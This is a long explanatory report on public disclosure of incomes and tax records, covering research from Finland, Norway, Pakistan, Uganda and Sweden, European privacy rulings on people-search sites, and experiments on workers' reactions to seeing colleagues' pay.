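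Some earlier experiments had led researchers to expect a larger effect on support for redistribution. In one, passers-by in a poor South African neighbourhood were more likely to sign a petition for a wealth tax if they saw an expensive car that researchers had placed there. In survey experiments, people answered questions about redistribution after learning that they were poorer than they had thought. Such experiments measure immediate reactions to a surprising fact about people's own lives. The tax day reveals the incomes of strangers at the top every year, and most Finns had lived through several before their interview, so the study measured the effect of one more. The repeated releases have not made Finns especially well informed. In 2020, 79% of them overestimated the top tenth's share of national income, compared with an average of 77% across the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

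Not all survey experiments have found large effects, either. In one American experiment, information about inequality made people much more concerned about it but hardly changed which policies they supported, unless they were also given concrete examples of policies that would reduce it. Dunaiski and Tukiainen think something similar happens in Finland, where coverage of the tax day is mostly about who earns what, with little about what the government could do. *Redistributive Preferences and Their Determinants*, in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a trial designed around the November 2024 tax day that combines the event with a video explaining what taxes and public spending do.

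## Does public disclosure make people pay more tax?

Public tax records may make some people unhappier, but they may also lead more people to pay what they owe. People may pay because they fear that a suspicious neighbour will report them (Norway's economic crime agency has a phone number for such tips), or because they would be ashamed if the neighbour knew they were underpaying.

Both fit into a simple version of the standard economic model of tax evasion. Hiding income is worthwhile if

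T > p × (T + F) + S

where T is the tax saved, p is the chance of getting caught, F is the fine and S is the expected cost of other people's disapproval. Tips raise p, and shame raises S.

Disclosure can also lead some people to report less income to avoid attention. Until the mid-2000s, Japan published taxable incomes above 40 million yen, then about $400,000. According to research that Bø and colleagues describe, suspiciously many people and companies reported incomes just below that threshold, and disclosure did not seem to raise reported business income overall.

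### Norway's door-to-door tax lists

Norwegian wage earners can hide very little income because their employers report their pay to the tax office, but business owners have more room to cheat. Bø and colleagues therefore first compared the two groups, and found that business owners' reported incomes had not grown faster than wage earners' after the lists went online in 2001. But Norway also entered a recession that year, which may have hurt businesses more than employees.

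A better comparison came from a local custom. Before 2001, football clubs and community bands in some towns raised money by selling copies of the local tax list door to door. In Eidskog, a copy cost 50 kroner, about $6, and helped pay for children's activities. People in these towns could already look up their neighbours at home, so online publication changed less for them. The researchers found 31 municipalities with such sales and 106 without, and followed about 370,000 people across these municipalities from 1997 to 2004.

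| Growth in average reported income, 1997–2000 to 2001–2004 | No printed lists before 2001 | Printed lists before 2001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owners | 18.41% | 16.06% | 2.35 points |
| Wage earners | 19.92% | 20.05% | −0.13 points |

Comparing wage earners across the two groups of towns helps check whether one group was simply doing better. Subtracting the wage earners' difference (−0.13 points) from the business owners' difference (2.35 points) gives 2.48 points. After adjusting for education, local unemployment and other characteristics, Bø and colleagues estimate that the online lists raised business owners' reported income by 3.1%.

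When Bø and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the lists had gone online in 1999, the effect disappeared, which suggests that the two groups of towns were not already drifting apart. But when they sorted the towns into two groups at random 100 times, they found a statistically significant "effect" 11 times, when chance should produce about five. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the main estimate implies. A more cautious method, which allows for links between people in the same town, is compatible with an effect of anything from about 1% to 5%. They also found no effect among taxi drivers and restaurant owners, two groups the tax authorities were watching especially closely, and could not explain why.

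If the effect was 3.1%, the lists would have brought in about 0.6 billion kroner a year, or 0.1% of Norway's tax revenue excluding oil. Most Norwegians' income came from wages, which the tax office could already see.

### Why being looked up made no difference

Bø and colleagues found that business owners reported more income after it became easy for anyone in the country to look people up. Reck and colleagues studied whether people reported more after learning that someone had looked them up, and found that they did not. Both findings can be true, because the search data begin in 2014, when Norwegians had already been easy to look up for 13 years. A builder who started declaring his cash jobs in 2001, in case a customer looked him up, would have nothing more to declare when he learned that one had.

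Successful deterrence would also reduce searching, because business owners who expect their neighbours to report them cheat less, which gives the neighbours less reason to check. Reck and colleagues similarly note that disclosure may deter evasion even when hardly anyone searches for cheats.

The later finding counts against one version of the shame explanation, that people pay more once they know an acquaintance has seen their figures. But the searchers named in the log were usually curious friends or colleagues, and many of the people they looked up must have been wage earners with little to hide. Far fewer people were searching by then, which may also have weakened the deterrent, but neither study tested this.

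### Pakistan's common names

Bø and colleagues suspected that the 3% effect they found in Norway might be close to the most disclosure could achieve, since few countries reveal as much. In Pakistan, where evasion is much more widespread, the effect seems to have been about three times as large.

In 2012 Pakistani journalists reported that about 66% of members of parliament, including 34 of 55 federal ministers, had not filed a tax return for the latest year. About a fifth did not have a tax number. The main opposition party promised to publish everyone's tax payments, won the 2013 election and did so. Since then the government has published a directory every year as a searchable file, with search instructions on the title page.

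The directory gives each taxpayer's name, the tax paid, and an identification number that few others know. Many Pakistanis share the same full name. The most common, Muhammad Aslam, appears 15,598 times in four years of directories, while about a third of taxpayers have a name that nobody else in the directory shares. In *How Do Taxpayers Respond to Public Disclosure and Social Recognition Programs?*, Slemrod, Rehman and Waseem (2020) compared self-employed people with unique names, whom the directory fully exposed, with people whose names were so common that it hardly exposed them.

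After publication began, tax payments by people with rarer names rose by 9 log points, or about 9%, relative to payments by people with common names. The effect was strongest for the rarest names and faded out for names that appeared around 300 times. The two groups' payments had moved together in the six years before the directory, so people with rarer names were probably not just getting richer faster. The estimate may be too low, because the main method would miss any increase that both groups shared, and a rougher comparison with wage earners suggests that people with common names also paid more.

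People with common names are hard to identify in the tax directory, but this protection may not last. The tax board's website showed the address registered under an identification number, but users had to enter the numbers one at a time, and security features blocked automated look-ups. An AI agent that could use other public data to match directory entries to people would also expose those with common names, such as Muhammad Aslam. Judging by how people with rarer names responded to disclosure, some of them would then pay more tax.

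Members of parliament had no such protection, because a separate directory listed their constituencies. In a column for VoxEU, the same researchers reported that the share of members filing a return rose from around 30% to more than 90%, and that the tax they reported rose by more than 40 log points, or about half. As expected, the response was no different for members with common names. The newspaper scandal makes it hard to tell how much of this was due to the directory alone. Still, politicians had more to lose than shopkeepers, since journalists were watching them and voters could remove them. Members who paid more tax did better in the 2018 election, although that could be because richer candidates have more money to spend on campaigns.

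Pakistan also gave an honour card to the top 100 taxpayers in each of four categories: companies, partnerships, the self-employed and wage earners. If taxpayers valued the card, those near the cutoff should have paid more to get onto the list or stay on it. Slemrod and colleagues found that the tax reported by those ranked 70th to 130th grew about 17 log points faster than that of other top taxpayers. But the card came with fast-track immigration, free passports and an invitation to a ceremony hosted by the prime minister, so the result does not show that recognition alone makes people pay more tax.

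### Naming people who owe tax

Lists of unpaid tax bills isolate the effect of shame better than lists of incomes do, because the tax office already knows what each debtor owes and learns nothing from a neighbour's tip. If publishing these lists makes people pay, it should be because they care what others know about them.

Public lists of tax debtors are common. Slemrod and colleagues report that half of OECD countries could legally publish tax debtors' names in 2015, and nearly 90% of those did so. In the United States, 23 states kept lists online. In Bangalore, India, the government has gone further and sent drummers to the homes and offices of people who refused to pay, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. The Irish tax agency says people often confess at the start of an audit to stay off its quarterly list of defaulters.

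Perez-Truglia and Troiano (2015), in *Shaming Tax Delinquents*, tested the American approach by sending letters to 34,334 people with overdue taxes in Kansas, Kentucky and Wisconsin. The letters varied at random, and people were more likely to pay when their debts became more visible to others. Dwenger and Treber's *Shaming for Tax Enforcement* studied a national policy of naming tax debtors in Slovenia. Its main finding, as reported by Slemrod and colleagues, was that taxpayers cut their debts by 8.5% to avoid being named. The response was stronger in industries where a firm's reputation matters more.

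These results show that people will pay to stay off a list, but not that they are ashamed of owing tax. A large tax debt also suggests a large income, and some people may dislike having strangers read about their finances. To distinguish shame from a wish for privacy, researchers need to study a list that people would be proud to appear on.

### Shame and privacy in Kampala

*No shame in my name* (Manwaring and Regan, 2026) describes an experiment in Kampala, Uganda, that used both kinds of list. The city taxes landlords 6% of the estimated rental income from each property. Owners pay the bill on only 10–11% of properties in a given year, and the city rarely has the means to punish those who don't pay. Working with the city authority, the researchers sent text messages to roughly 70,000 owners, randomly assigned to different groups.

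In May and June 2021, everyone got a notice of the amount due. One group then got simple reminders. A second group learned that the city would publicly report them as defaulters if they did not pay, and a third group learned that the city would publicly recognise their contribution if they paid.

In the reminder group, owners paid the bill for 3.4% of properties. This is low partly because the experiment excluded anyone who had already paid that year. The threat of being named raised the payment rate by 0.58 percentage points, or 17%, similar to the 21% increase that Perez-Truglia and Troiano found in the United States. But the promise of recognition from the city lowered it by 0.55 points, or 16%.

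Manwaring and Regan explain this by pointing out that both lists reveal the same secret, which is that the person owns rental property. Someone who wants to keep this quiet should pay to stay off the list of defaulters and refuse to pay to stay off the list of contributors. Shame about owing tax, or pride in paying it, should make people more likely to pay in both cases. In simplified form:

effect of threatened naming = shame + privacy

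effect of promised recognition = shame − privacy

Adding the two figures cancels out the effect of privacy and leaves only the effect of shame. The sum is 0.58 − 0.55 = 0.03 points, which is close to zero. This assumes landlords thought people were equally likely to notice them on either list. That is plausible, since they believed about half of owners paid and so would have expected the lists to be similar in length.

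The experiment is less conclusive about shame than the paper's title suggests. The reported p-value of 0.94 implies that the sum could be off by roughly 0.7 points in either direction, more than the whole effect of the threat, so shame may have played some part. The evidence that privacy mattered is stronger, because shame alone cannot explain why a promise of praise put people off.

Interviews with 56 owners in 2024 support the privacy explanation. Of these owners, 96% saw disadvantages in having their ownership made public. Over a third expected requests for money from relatives outside the home, and almost a quarter mentioned robbery. One said that once people know you own a building, "the family is on your neck". In an earlier survey, more than 70% of owners called not paying the tax "wrong but understandable".

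This may also explain why recognition worked in Pakistan and backfired in Kampala. The 100 biggest taxpayers in a category probably cannot hide that they are rich, and Pakistan offered them privileges in return. Kampala offered only publicity, and a landlord there may have kept a rental house secret even from a spouse.

If threats of naming work mainly because people want privacy, they lose their effect once the information is public. Manwaring and Regan expect the effect to fade if the city repeats the exercise, because people it has already named have less privacy to protect. AI search could weaken the effect before the city names anyone. A relative who can ask an AI agent which buildings a cousin owns doesn't need the city's list, so the cousin gains little by paying the tax to stay off it.

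### What readers learn from the list

People who read a list of tax debtors also learn that others are not paying. In November and December 2021, Manwaring and Regan sent randomly chosen owners the names of people who had or had not paid before the June deadline. The payment rate was 3.1% among owners who got only reminders, and seeing the names of defaulters lowered it by 0.65 percentage points, or 21%.

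Seeing the names of people who had paid also lowered it, by 0.78 points, probably because owners had overestimated how many others paid. In a survey after the experiment, those who had not received a list thought that 53% of properties in the city paid, when the true figure was about 10%. Both lists seem to have lowered these estimates, especially estimates of how many owners of the most expensive properties paid. One man said that a few names were discouraging, because the city would surely have given a percentage if most people had paid. However, only one of these changes in belief, among people who had received the list of defaulters, remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

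Imagine a city that applies each policy to 10,000 properties. The table shows how many more or fewer would pay.

| Policy | Effect of the warning or promise | Effect of reading the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name people who don't pay | +58 | −65 | −7 |
| Recognise people who do | −55 | −78 | −133 |
| Remind people of legal penalties | +129 | no list | +129 |

The threat of being named leads 58 more owners to pay, but publishing the list then leads 65 others not to. The net effect of 7 fewer owners paying is too close to zero to show that naming reduces payment, but it suggests that the policy achieves little.

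The total also depends on how many people read the list. If the city warns every owner but only half of them see the names, the second effect falls to about −33 and the policy produces a net gain of 25 payments. It breaks even when about 89% of owners see the list (58 ÷ 65). The city could not keep the whole benefit while hiding the list, because people would stop worrying about being named if nobody read it.

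Publication might work better where most people already pay. A Norwegian who expects widespread cheating but finds that the neighbours declare plausible incomes could become more willing to pay. Manwaring and Regan expect shame to have a better effect in such places, and people to react better to the lists, but no neighbourhood in Kampala had a high enough payment rate to test this.

Text messages that mentioned the city's legal powers, such as taking owners to court, raised payment by 1.29 points, more than twice as much as the threat of publicity did (last row of the table). They cost no more to send and exposed nobody, which weakens the case for naming. But most owners who received them still did not pay, and the effect would probably wear off if the city never used those powers.

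### Telling only the tax office

Disclosure to an authority doesn't expose a landlord to pressure from family or show other taxpayers a list that could discourage them. It also has a better record of reducing evasion. In a Danish experiment reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, auditors thoroughly checked a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. People had evaded tax on 37% of the income that only they reported, but on 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others also reported to the tax office. Some of this gap may exist because different people earn the two kinds of income, but it is still far larger than any effect public lists have had.

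For a long time the system had a large gap because foreign banks did not report to their customers' home countries. Owners may have declared as few as 10% of offshore accounts. An early international agreement let tax offices ask tax havens for information about suspected evaders, but it had little effect. One problem is that a tax office must know whom to suspect before it can ask.

In 2013 the G20 group of large economies committed to automatic exchange of bank account information. Banks must identify accounts that belong to foreigners, including those held through personal holding companies, and send the details to the owners' home governments without waiting for a request. More than 100 countries have adopted the system. *Global Financial Transparency and Offshore Wealth Accumulation* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) used a Norwegian register of cross-border bank transfers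 to study what changed.

One part of the study followed households that had sent more than 100,000 kroner to a tax haven in a year. Norway taxes its residents on their wealth and capital income worldwide, so moving money abroad should not by itself lower a household's tax bill. But after transfers made before the 2013 commitment, households' tax payments fell by about 7% and their reported financial wealth by 19%, while their wages stayed the same. The obvious explanation is that people were hiding the money. For transfers from 2013 onwards, both falls were about 1% or less and not statistically significant.

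The change in reported wealth is the more convincing of the two, because the tax estimates are imprecise enough that the difference between 7% and 1% could just about be chance.

The exchange also seems to have deterred people from sending money to havens. Before 2013, moving from the middle of the wealth distribution to the top 0.1% raised a household's chance of making a large transfer to a haven in a given year by almost 0.4 percentage points, about 30 times the starting level. Afterwards, the increase was only about 0.05 points. Newly rich households remained just as likely to send money to foreign countries that aren't havens, so the decline was specific to havens.

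Some evaders may instead have put their money into assets that the exchange does not cover, such as property. Alstadsæter and colleagues found no increase in transfers to havens through holding companies, although people who became rich after 2013 were more likely to set one up. They suggest that these owners were mostly deferring tax legally.

Automatic exchange has not stopped people from keeping money in tax havens. Faye, Godar and colleagues (2025), in *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023*, found that households' offshore wealth has stayed at roughly the same share of the world economy since 2001, although some of Switzerland's share of it has shifted to Asian financial centres, Britain and the United States. This is compatible with the Norwegian results, since people can keep money offshore and declare it. But Norway has an efficient tax office and an unusual amount of data about its residents.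 A country that receives the same bank files but lacks the staff to match them to taxpayers may gain much less, at least until software can do the matching.

People lose some privacy even when they tell only the tax office. Slemrod and Vergara, in *Optimal Tax Information With Privacy Concerns*, distinguish between revealing how well off someone is and revealing the details of their income, and treat both as losses that a government should weigh against better enforcement. Tax offices can also leak information. But Slemrod (2025), in *Tax Privacy*, argues that keeping relevant information from the government also harms society by making taxes less fair and less efficient. Few researchers have tried to measure how much people value tax privacy, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the benefits of giving the government more information outweigh the loss of privacy. In Kampala, the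 city already had the landlords' names, properties and unpaid bills, and most of the harms they described came from relatives, friends and robbers finding out. But one landlord also worried that the national revenue authority would see the list and ask for more tax.

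## Are public records used to harm the people in them?

Landlords in Kampala worried that robbers would use a public list of property owners to choose their victims. Sweden is a good place to check whether criminals use public records this way, because companies there sell searchable profiles of most of the population.

### How public records became a product

Swedes have had a legal right to read government documents since 1766. Anyone can see most court judgments, property values and car registrations, and rarely has to give a reason. For a long time the effort involved still protected people, because anyone who wanted a full picture of a neighbour had to contact several offices.

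Companies now do this work for their customers. The Austrian campaign group noyb (2024) described one of them, MrKoll, in a complaint to Sweden's privacy authority. MrKoll says on its website that around 8.4 million people aged 16 or over are searchable, and it invites customers to "Keep track of who is moving in!" According to noyb, it sells home addresses, phone numbers, property values, car ownership and court cases to anyone.

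Lexbase specialises in court cases and Ratsit in finances. Perez-Truglia reports that in 2006 Ratsit put Swedish tax records online with a search tool like the Norwegian ones, but the Chancellor of Justice soon had it taken down. When the tool returned, searches cost money and were no longer anonymous.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, would normally restrict such businesses. It gives people a right to have their data deleted in many situations, and it allows only public authorities to keep a complete register of criminal convictions. But Sweden exempted anything covered by its constitutional protection for free expression, and a website can get that protection by obtaining a publishing certificate. The applicant must appoint a responsible editor, operate from Sweden and choose a name that people won't confuse with another service, but nobody checks whether the site does any journalism.

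Applications for certificates nearly tripled in 2018, the year the GDPR took effect, according to a report by the privacy authority, IMY. Some applicants probably wanted a way around the new law. In October 2023, a man asked MrKoll to remove him, and the company refused within hours, saying the GDPR did not affect its database. It made exceptions only for people with a protected identity or a confidentiality marking in the population register.

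### Complaints, fears and counted crimes

IMY's earlier report counted just over 750 complaints from Swedes about these sites. By November 2026, the authority had received roughly 3,800 complaints about four companies, including MrKoll and Lexbase, according to Kollega's *IMY* (2026).

The complaints amount to roughly one for every 2,200 people on MrKoll, but they are poor evidence of how often criminals use the sites. Many people complain because they dislike being listed, and pensioners who lose their savings to fraudsters usually don't know how the fraudsters found them.

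The complaints do show what people are afraid of. IMY (2024) gives the example of criminals choosing victims by their age, whether they live alone or whether they own a valuable vehicle. The bankers' association Finance Sweden goes further and says that criminals in all probability use search sites to identify and research fraud targets. It adds that fraud against older people has been rising.

This is plausible, since a caller posing as someone's bank is more convincing if he knows her name, age and address. But fraud could also have risen for other reasons, such as more older people banking online, and banks have an interest in blaming something other than their own security. Finance Sweden gives its judgement of the sites' role but no count of cases.

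The most serious allegation is that search sites help gangs attack rivals' families by selling their addresses. Noyb's press release links to a Guardian report from February 2024 about Sweden's freedom of information laws and deadly bombings. Even a few such attacks would be a strong argument against selling addresses so freely. However, individual cases cannot show how many attacks the sites made possible, because gang members may already know where their rivals' families live.

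Some harm doesn't depend on a crime. Noyb found that anyone who bought the records of one woman's court case could read her young daughter's full name and date of birth. MrKoll also named two women because they shared an address with a violent racist. These cases are anecdotes too, but they show that a record about one person can expose others who did nothing wrong.

### Why Norwegian police were not worried

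Opponents of Norway's online tax lists also warned that criminals would use them to find rich victims. Norwegian police told the Ministry of Justice that their investigations had ruled this out as a significant concern, according to a 2010 newspaper report that Perez-Truglia cites. The lists were at their most open then. If burglars had regularly used them, police would probably have come across some who said so.

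The police could still have missed many cases. People searched the lists anonymously at the time, so an investigator would usually learn about a search only if the offender admitted it or left a trace on a phone or computer. The letter is also a general assessment that reached the public through a newspaper, and it doesn't rule out occasional misuse.

The Norwegian police and the Swedish banks could both be right, because the two countries made different facts searchable. A Norwegian entry gave someone's income, wealth and rough location. That adds little for a burglar, who can already find rich people by walking through an expensive neighbourhood. A Swedish profile can give an 82-year-old's age, address and phone number together, which is much more useful to a phone scammer. If this explains the difference, the danger comes mainly from combining facts about one person. Norway limited such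 combining in 2011 when it banned people from republishing the lists.

The harm that Norwegian newspapers did report came from people the victims knew. Perez-Truglia cites reports that children from poorer families were bullied after classmates learned their parents' incomes. Nobody seems to have counted these cases either, but they fit the evidence that most people used the lists to look up people they knew.

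### Two American repeals

The United States opened income tax records to the public twice between the world wars, and Congress reversed the decision both times. A 1924 law let anyone see how much income tax a person had paid, and newspapers printed long lists of names and amounts. Opponents said this mostly satisfied idle curiosity, and Congress ended publication of the amounts in 1926.

In 1934 Congress tried again, requiring taxpayers to report their income, deductions and tax on a pink form that the public would be able to inspect. A conservative group called the Sentinels of the Republic campaigned against these "pink slips", and opponents warned that kidnappers and swindlers would use them. Many Americans took the warning seriously because in February 1935 a jury convicted a man of murdering the kidnapped baby of the aviator Charles Lindbergh. Congress repealed the rule that spring,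 before the public could see any of the forms.

No one therefore found out whether disclosure would have led to kidnappings. The fear may have been exaggerated, since people already knew the Lindberghs were rich without seeing a tax form. But the episode shows that fear of crime can end a disclosure policy without any evidence that criminals would use the information.

### How Sweden began to close its records

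In Sweden, most of the pressure to restrict the search sites has come from data protection law rather than crime figures. The Swedish Supreme Court (2025) noted that two government bills to protect data about criminal offences failed to become law. Parliament did allow restrictions on databases that expose especially sensitive facts, such as people's health or sexual orientation.

In November 2024, a government inquiry again proposed narrowing the constitutional protection. Changing the Swedish constitution takes two votes in parliament with a general election in between. The exemption was still in place in November 2026, when IMY had to rely on EU law to override it.

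The courts acted faster. Trobar, which sells a legal database to employers and other organisations, had asked a district court for its judgments and other documents in criminal cases. One of its services alerted customers whenever a particular person appeared in a new document. In February 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that Trobar could have the documents, but could not let customers see or search by names, personal numbers or addresses, or receive alerts about individuals. In *GDPR and the Criminal Judgments I* (2025), the court also attached conditions to another company's request for a large number of documents.

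The Supreme Court relied on a secrecy rule that depends on what the recipient is likely to do with the data. Sweden has had a similar rule since 1973, when lawmakers already worried that people would build new registers from old ones. A person can still get a single criminal judgment on request, but a company that asks for thousands may face restrictions. In effect, the rule gives some legal protection to practical obscurity, the privacy people have when records about them are public but hard to gather.

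AI could weaken this protection. Officials consider the rule only when they have a concrete reason for concern, such as a bulk request, and they might not notice an AI agent making many small requests under different names. Removing names may not be enough either, because judgments describe events in detail and language models can already identify some people from much less detail.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in July 2026. A Swedish court had convicted a man in January 2011, and Lexbase kept the judgment online until February 2024, according to *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB* (2026). *EU-domstolen* (Eriksson, 2026) reports that the authorities had by then cleared the conviction from the official criminal register. The man sued for 300,000 kronor, about €26,000. Under Swedish law his only option was a defamation claim, which is hard to win when the information is true.

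The court ruled that countries can exempt journalism and academic, artistic or literary work from parts of the GDPR, but not other uses of personal data. According to its press release, *GDPR* (2026), journalism involves checking facts and either editing the material or at least following an editorial policy. Simply selling information about convictions online does not usually qualify. The case was back before the Swedish court in October (Eriksson, *Efter förhandsavgörandet*, 2026). Even if the man wins, he may get much less than he asked for, because Swedish courts normally award 3,000–5,000 kronor for this kind of harm (Chambers, *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*, 2026).

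One possible way around the ruling was to add some text and call the result journalism. In October 2026 a Swedish appeal court refused to give the news agency Vivalto certain criminal case documents from the prosecution authority, holding that crime databases with AI-generated articles are not journalism (Kindbom, 2026, *Nyhetsbyrå nekas få ut handlingar*). If the court had decided otherwise, a company could have had a language model write an article about each judgment for a few cents, then sold much the same database as news.

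IMY had thought that the constitution barred it from supervising sites with publishing certificates, but on 3 November 2026 it reprimanded four of them. MrKoll and Upplysning had failed to respect people's right to have their data deleted, while Lexbase and Krimfup had unlawfully handled data about crimes (Karpmyr, 2026, in *IMY*). Lexbase and Krimfup must now stop users from finding such data by searching for a name, personal number or address. The authority's director general, Eric Leijonram, said of Sweden's search services that "anyone can easily map us".

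These decisions do more for people with convictions than for potential victims of fraud. MrKoll has to respect deletion requests, but people who never make one can remain searchable, along with their address and phone number. Older people living alone, whom complainants and banks worry about as potential victims, may be especially unlikely to know that they can ask for deletion.

Other EU countries will also have to restrict what they publish. In September 2026 the Court of Justice ruled on a Latvian law that put company shareholders' names, personal identification numbers and contact addresses online, where anyone could download them in bulk without identifying themselves. It held that even when countries have a good reason to publish, they cannot give the public such access without conditions, such as requiring people to show a legitimate interest (the CJEU's *EU law does not require the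 disclosure of information relating to all shareholders* (2026)). The 17 shareholders who brought the case had argued that dishonest people were likely to misuse the data.

### Who loses when the records close

Some people use the search sites to protect themselves. A November 2024 headline listed on the *Personuppgiftslagar* page of SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, quotes someone who feels unsafe "if I can't check out the men". Under IMY's decision, this person can no longer search Lexbase by a man's name to see whether he has been convicted of violence.

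Employers have a similar problem. Kollega, a trade union magazine, has reported a sharp increase in background checks, and some employers worry about criminals infiltrating their workplaces. But Chambers' legal guide called checks on criminal records "legally dubious" in March 2026, before the EU ruling made things harder for the databases. Private employers often need IMY's permission to handle data about offences. The government has asked an investigator to report by 11 March 2027 on what checks employers need and how to protect applicants' privacy.

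The search sites were already becoming less reliable. In September 2026 SVT reported that Lexbase, Krimfup and MrKoll had secretly deleted judgments for serious crimes after the offenders sued them, according to Ålandstidningen's *Domar raderas efter hot om stämning* (2026). It is unclear how many judgments they deleted, but someone who searched for a man and found nothing could not tell whether he had a clean record or had sued the company. The deletions were also unfair to people with minor convictions who could not afford to sue. IMY's decision at least protects both groups in the same way.

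### What would show how large the harm is

To find out how much crime the sites cause, researchers would need to know who looked up the victims. They could check the companies' search logs for a large sample of fraud and stalking victims in the month before each crime, and compare them with other people of the same age and income in the same area. If 12% of victims and 4% of the comparison group had been looked up, the sites might have played a part in roughly 8 of every 100 cases. Police could also record how often they find such searches on suspects' phones.

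A comparison like this could still mislead if the people looked up most are also at greater risk for other reasons. A woman with a violent former partner may be both looked up and attacked more often, even if he already knows where she lives. Profile removals would provide a better test if MrKoll receives more deletion requests than it can handle at once. Researchers could then compare fraud rates among people whose profiles it removes early with rates among those still waiting. The two groups should be fairly similar, since everyone in them asked to be removed.

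The restrictions on Lexbase and Krimfup let researchers study a different harm, which is employers and landlords rejecting people because of old convictions. If they were using the sites to do this, people with old convictions should find jobs and homes more easily once searches by name stop. Researchers could compare them with people whose convictions never appeared on the sites. They would also need to count crimes by people whom an employer or a prospective partner would have avoided after seeing their record, because otherwise the study would measure only the benefits of closing the records.

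## How do workers react to seeing colleagues' pay?

Some Norwegians used the online tax lists to look up colleagues. A colleague's pay can be more useful to know than a neighbour's, because a worker who finds that she earns less for the same job can ask for a raise or look for another employer. But the discovery may also make her miserable, or less willing to work hard.

### California's salary website

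The salaries of California's public employees had always been public, but seeing them required a written request. In March 2008 a newspaper, the Sacramento Bee, put them online with a search box. In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) used the new website for a randomised trial at three University of California campuses. They emailed a random selection of staff to tell them about the site, then surveyed everyone three to ten days later.

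Almost half of the staff who received the email had used the site, compared with about 19% of those who did not. At the Los Angeles campus, 87% of the people who looked because of the email checked salaries in their own department. Only about a quarter looked up high-profile employees, so they were mostly curious about people close to them, as in Norway.

Among staff who earned less than the median for their department, those who got the email were less satisfied with their pay and jobs, by a tenth of a standard deviation. The share who said they were very likely to look for a new job was 4.3 percentage points higher, an increase of about a fifth. Staff above the median showed no measurable change. Most of the effect came from the lowest-paid quarter of each department, and pay rank seemed to matter more than the size of the gap in dollars.

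These figures cover everyone who got the email, so they understate the effect on people who looked. The email led only 28 in every 100 recipients to use the site. If it affected nobody else, job-search intentions among those 28 rose by about 15 points (4.3 ÷ 0.28). The average worker would probably react less strongly, since people who care most about colleagues' pay are the most likely to click a link to it.

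Only about a fifth of staff answered the survey, and those who had received the email were less likely to answer. The email also mentioned "pay inequality", which could by itself have upset low-paid staff. To check for both problems, the researchers sent some Los Angeles staff a similar email about a website that listed only top administrators' pay. That email reduced the response rate by a similar amount but had no detectable effect on low-paid staff's satisfaction. The dissatisfaction therefore probably came from seeing colleagues' salaries.

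The fall in satisfaction suggests that the comparison hurt low-paid staff more than the prospect of a raise helped them. Those salaries could still have raised their hopes, because they show what the employer is willing to pay for similar work. As Card and colleagues point out, a worker can feel worse about her job and still expect to earn more in the long run.

### Peers and managers at a bank

The California survey shows how people felt, but not whether they worked less. *How Much Does Your Boss Make?* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2018) measured effort directly among 2,060 employees of a large commercial bank in Southeast Asia. The bank helped fund the research and employed Cullen at the time. Its standard contract forbids staff to share salary information.

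Each employee guessed the average salary of their peers, meaning people with the same job title in the same unit, and the average salary in a particular management position above them. Accurate guesses earned a reward. The researchers then randomly chose which employees would see the average pay of five peers and, separately, which would see the average pay of five managers. Everyone could revise their guesses afterwards. Over the next 90 days, the researchers tracked emails, sales, and the hours that headquarters staff spent in the office, measured by their entry-card swipes.

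For example, two employees might both underestimate their managers' pay by 20%. One sees the new figure and raises her guess by 10%, while the other doesn't see it and keeps his guess. If she then works 2% more than he does, and the same happens across many such pairs, the higher guess probably caused the extra work. The table shows the estimated effects of believing that each group earns 10% more.

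| Outcome over 90 days | Peers earn 10% more | Managers earn 10% more |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in the office | −9.4% | +1.5% |
| Emails sent | −4.3% | +1.3% |
| Sales | −7.3% | +1.1% (could be chance) |
| Chance of leaving the bank | +2.3 points | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

The estimate of how peers' pay affects hours is imprecise, because only 29% of the employees worked at headquarters. The data are compatible with a fall in hours of between almost zero and about 19%. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because emails and sales also fell.

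Employees' guesses about their peers' pay were off by 11.5% on average, so a 10% revision is large. Their guesses about managers' pay were off by 28% and were usually too low, so telling everyone what managers earn should raise effort overall. Guesses about peers were too high about as often as too low, and people who learned that their peers earned less than they had thought tended to work more. Publishing average peer pay might therefore change individual employees' effort a lot while hardly affecting the bank's total.

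Cullen and Perez-Truglia explain why the two kinds of news had opposite effects with a model of career prospects. In simplified form:

effort = c × (P − R) − resentment

An employee has more reason to work for a promotion when it would pay her more than she could negotiate without one, and when effort does more to improve her chances. Learning that managers earn more than she thought raises the salary she expects from a promotion, which motivates her to work harder. It could also make her resentful, but at the bank the motivating effect was stronger. Learning that peers earn more than she thought may also cause resentment, but it lets her ask for the same pay without a promotion too. Either effect would reduce effort, so the fall in effort doesn't prove that employees were resentful.

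The surveys contain some evidence of resentment, though. Employees who came to believe their peers earned more were less satisfied with their own pay, although this result is only marginally significant. Higher estimates of managers' pay had no such effect, even though managers typically earned at least twice as much as employees.

Two other results support the career explanation. When employees raised their estimate of managers' pay by 10%, the salary they expected for themselves in five years rose by 1.7%, while the one they expected in one year barely changed. Their hours rose by 2.1% if the management position was only a few promotions away and did not rise if it was further away, though the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. On average, employees put their chance of reaching the management position within five years at 56%. Cullen and Perez-Truglia would not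 expect the same response from drivers for a ride-hailing app, who have no such career ladder.

Economists distinguish horizontal pay transparency, which shows workers the pay of peers in their firm, from vertical pay transparency, which shows them the pay of people above or below them. The bank experiment suggests that vertical transparency can motivate people where promotion is realistic. It also shows a limit to Perez-Truglia's proposal to publish average pay instead of individual incomes. The bank's employees saw only averages, and those who learned that their peers earned more than they had thought still worked less.

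About a quarter of the bank's employees would have given up more than $650, over a week's pay for most of them, to see the managers' average salary. Yet 89% would have felt uncomfortable asking a colleague about their salary, and 80% would have given up money to stop the bank from sharing their own, according to *Is Pay Transparency Good?* (Cullen, 2023). An AI tool that estimates salaries would let people avoid asking, but it would not need the colleague's agreement and could be wrong. The bank's employees responded to what they believed, so an estimate that is 10% too high might discourage someone as much as if the colleague really earned that much.

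### When workers can see the reasons

At the bank, employees who worked harder earned only slightly more than their peers, so staff may have thought the pay differences came from luck or office politics. An experiment in India tested whether people mind unequal pay less when they can see a good reason for it.

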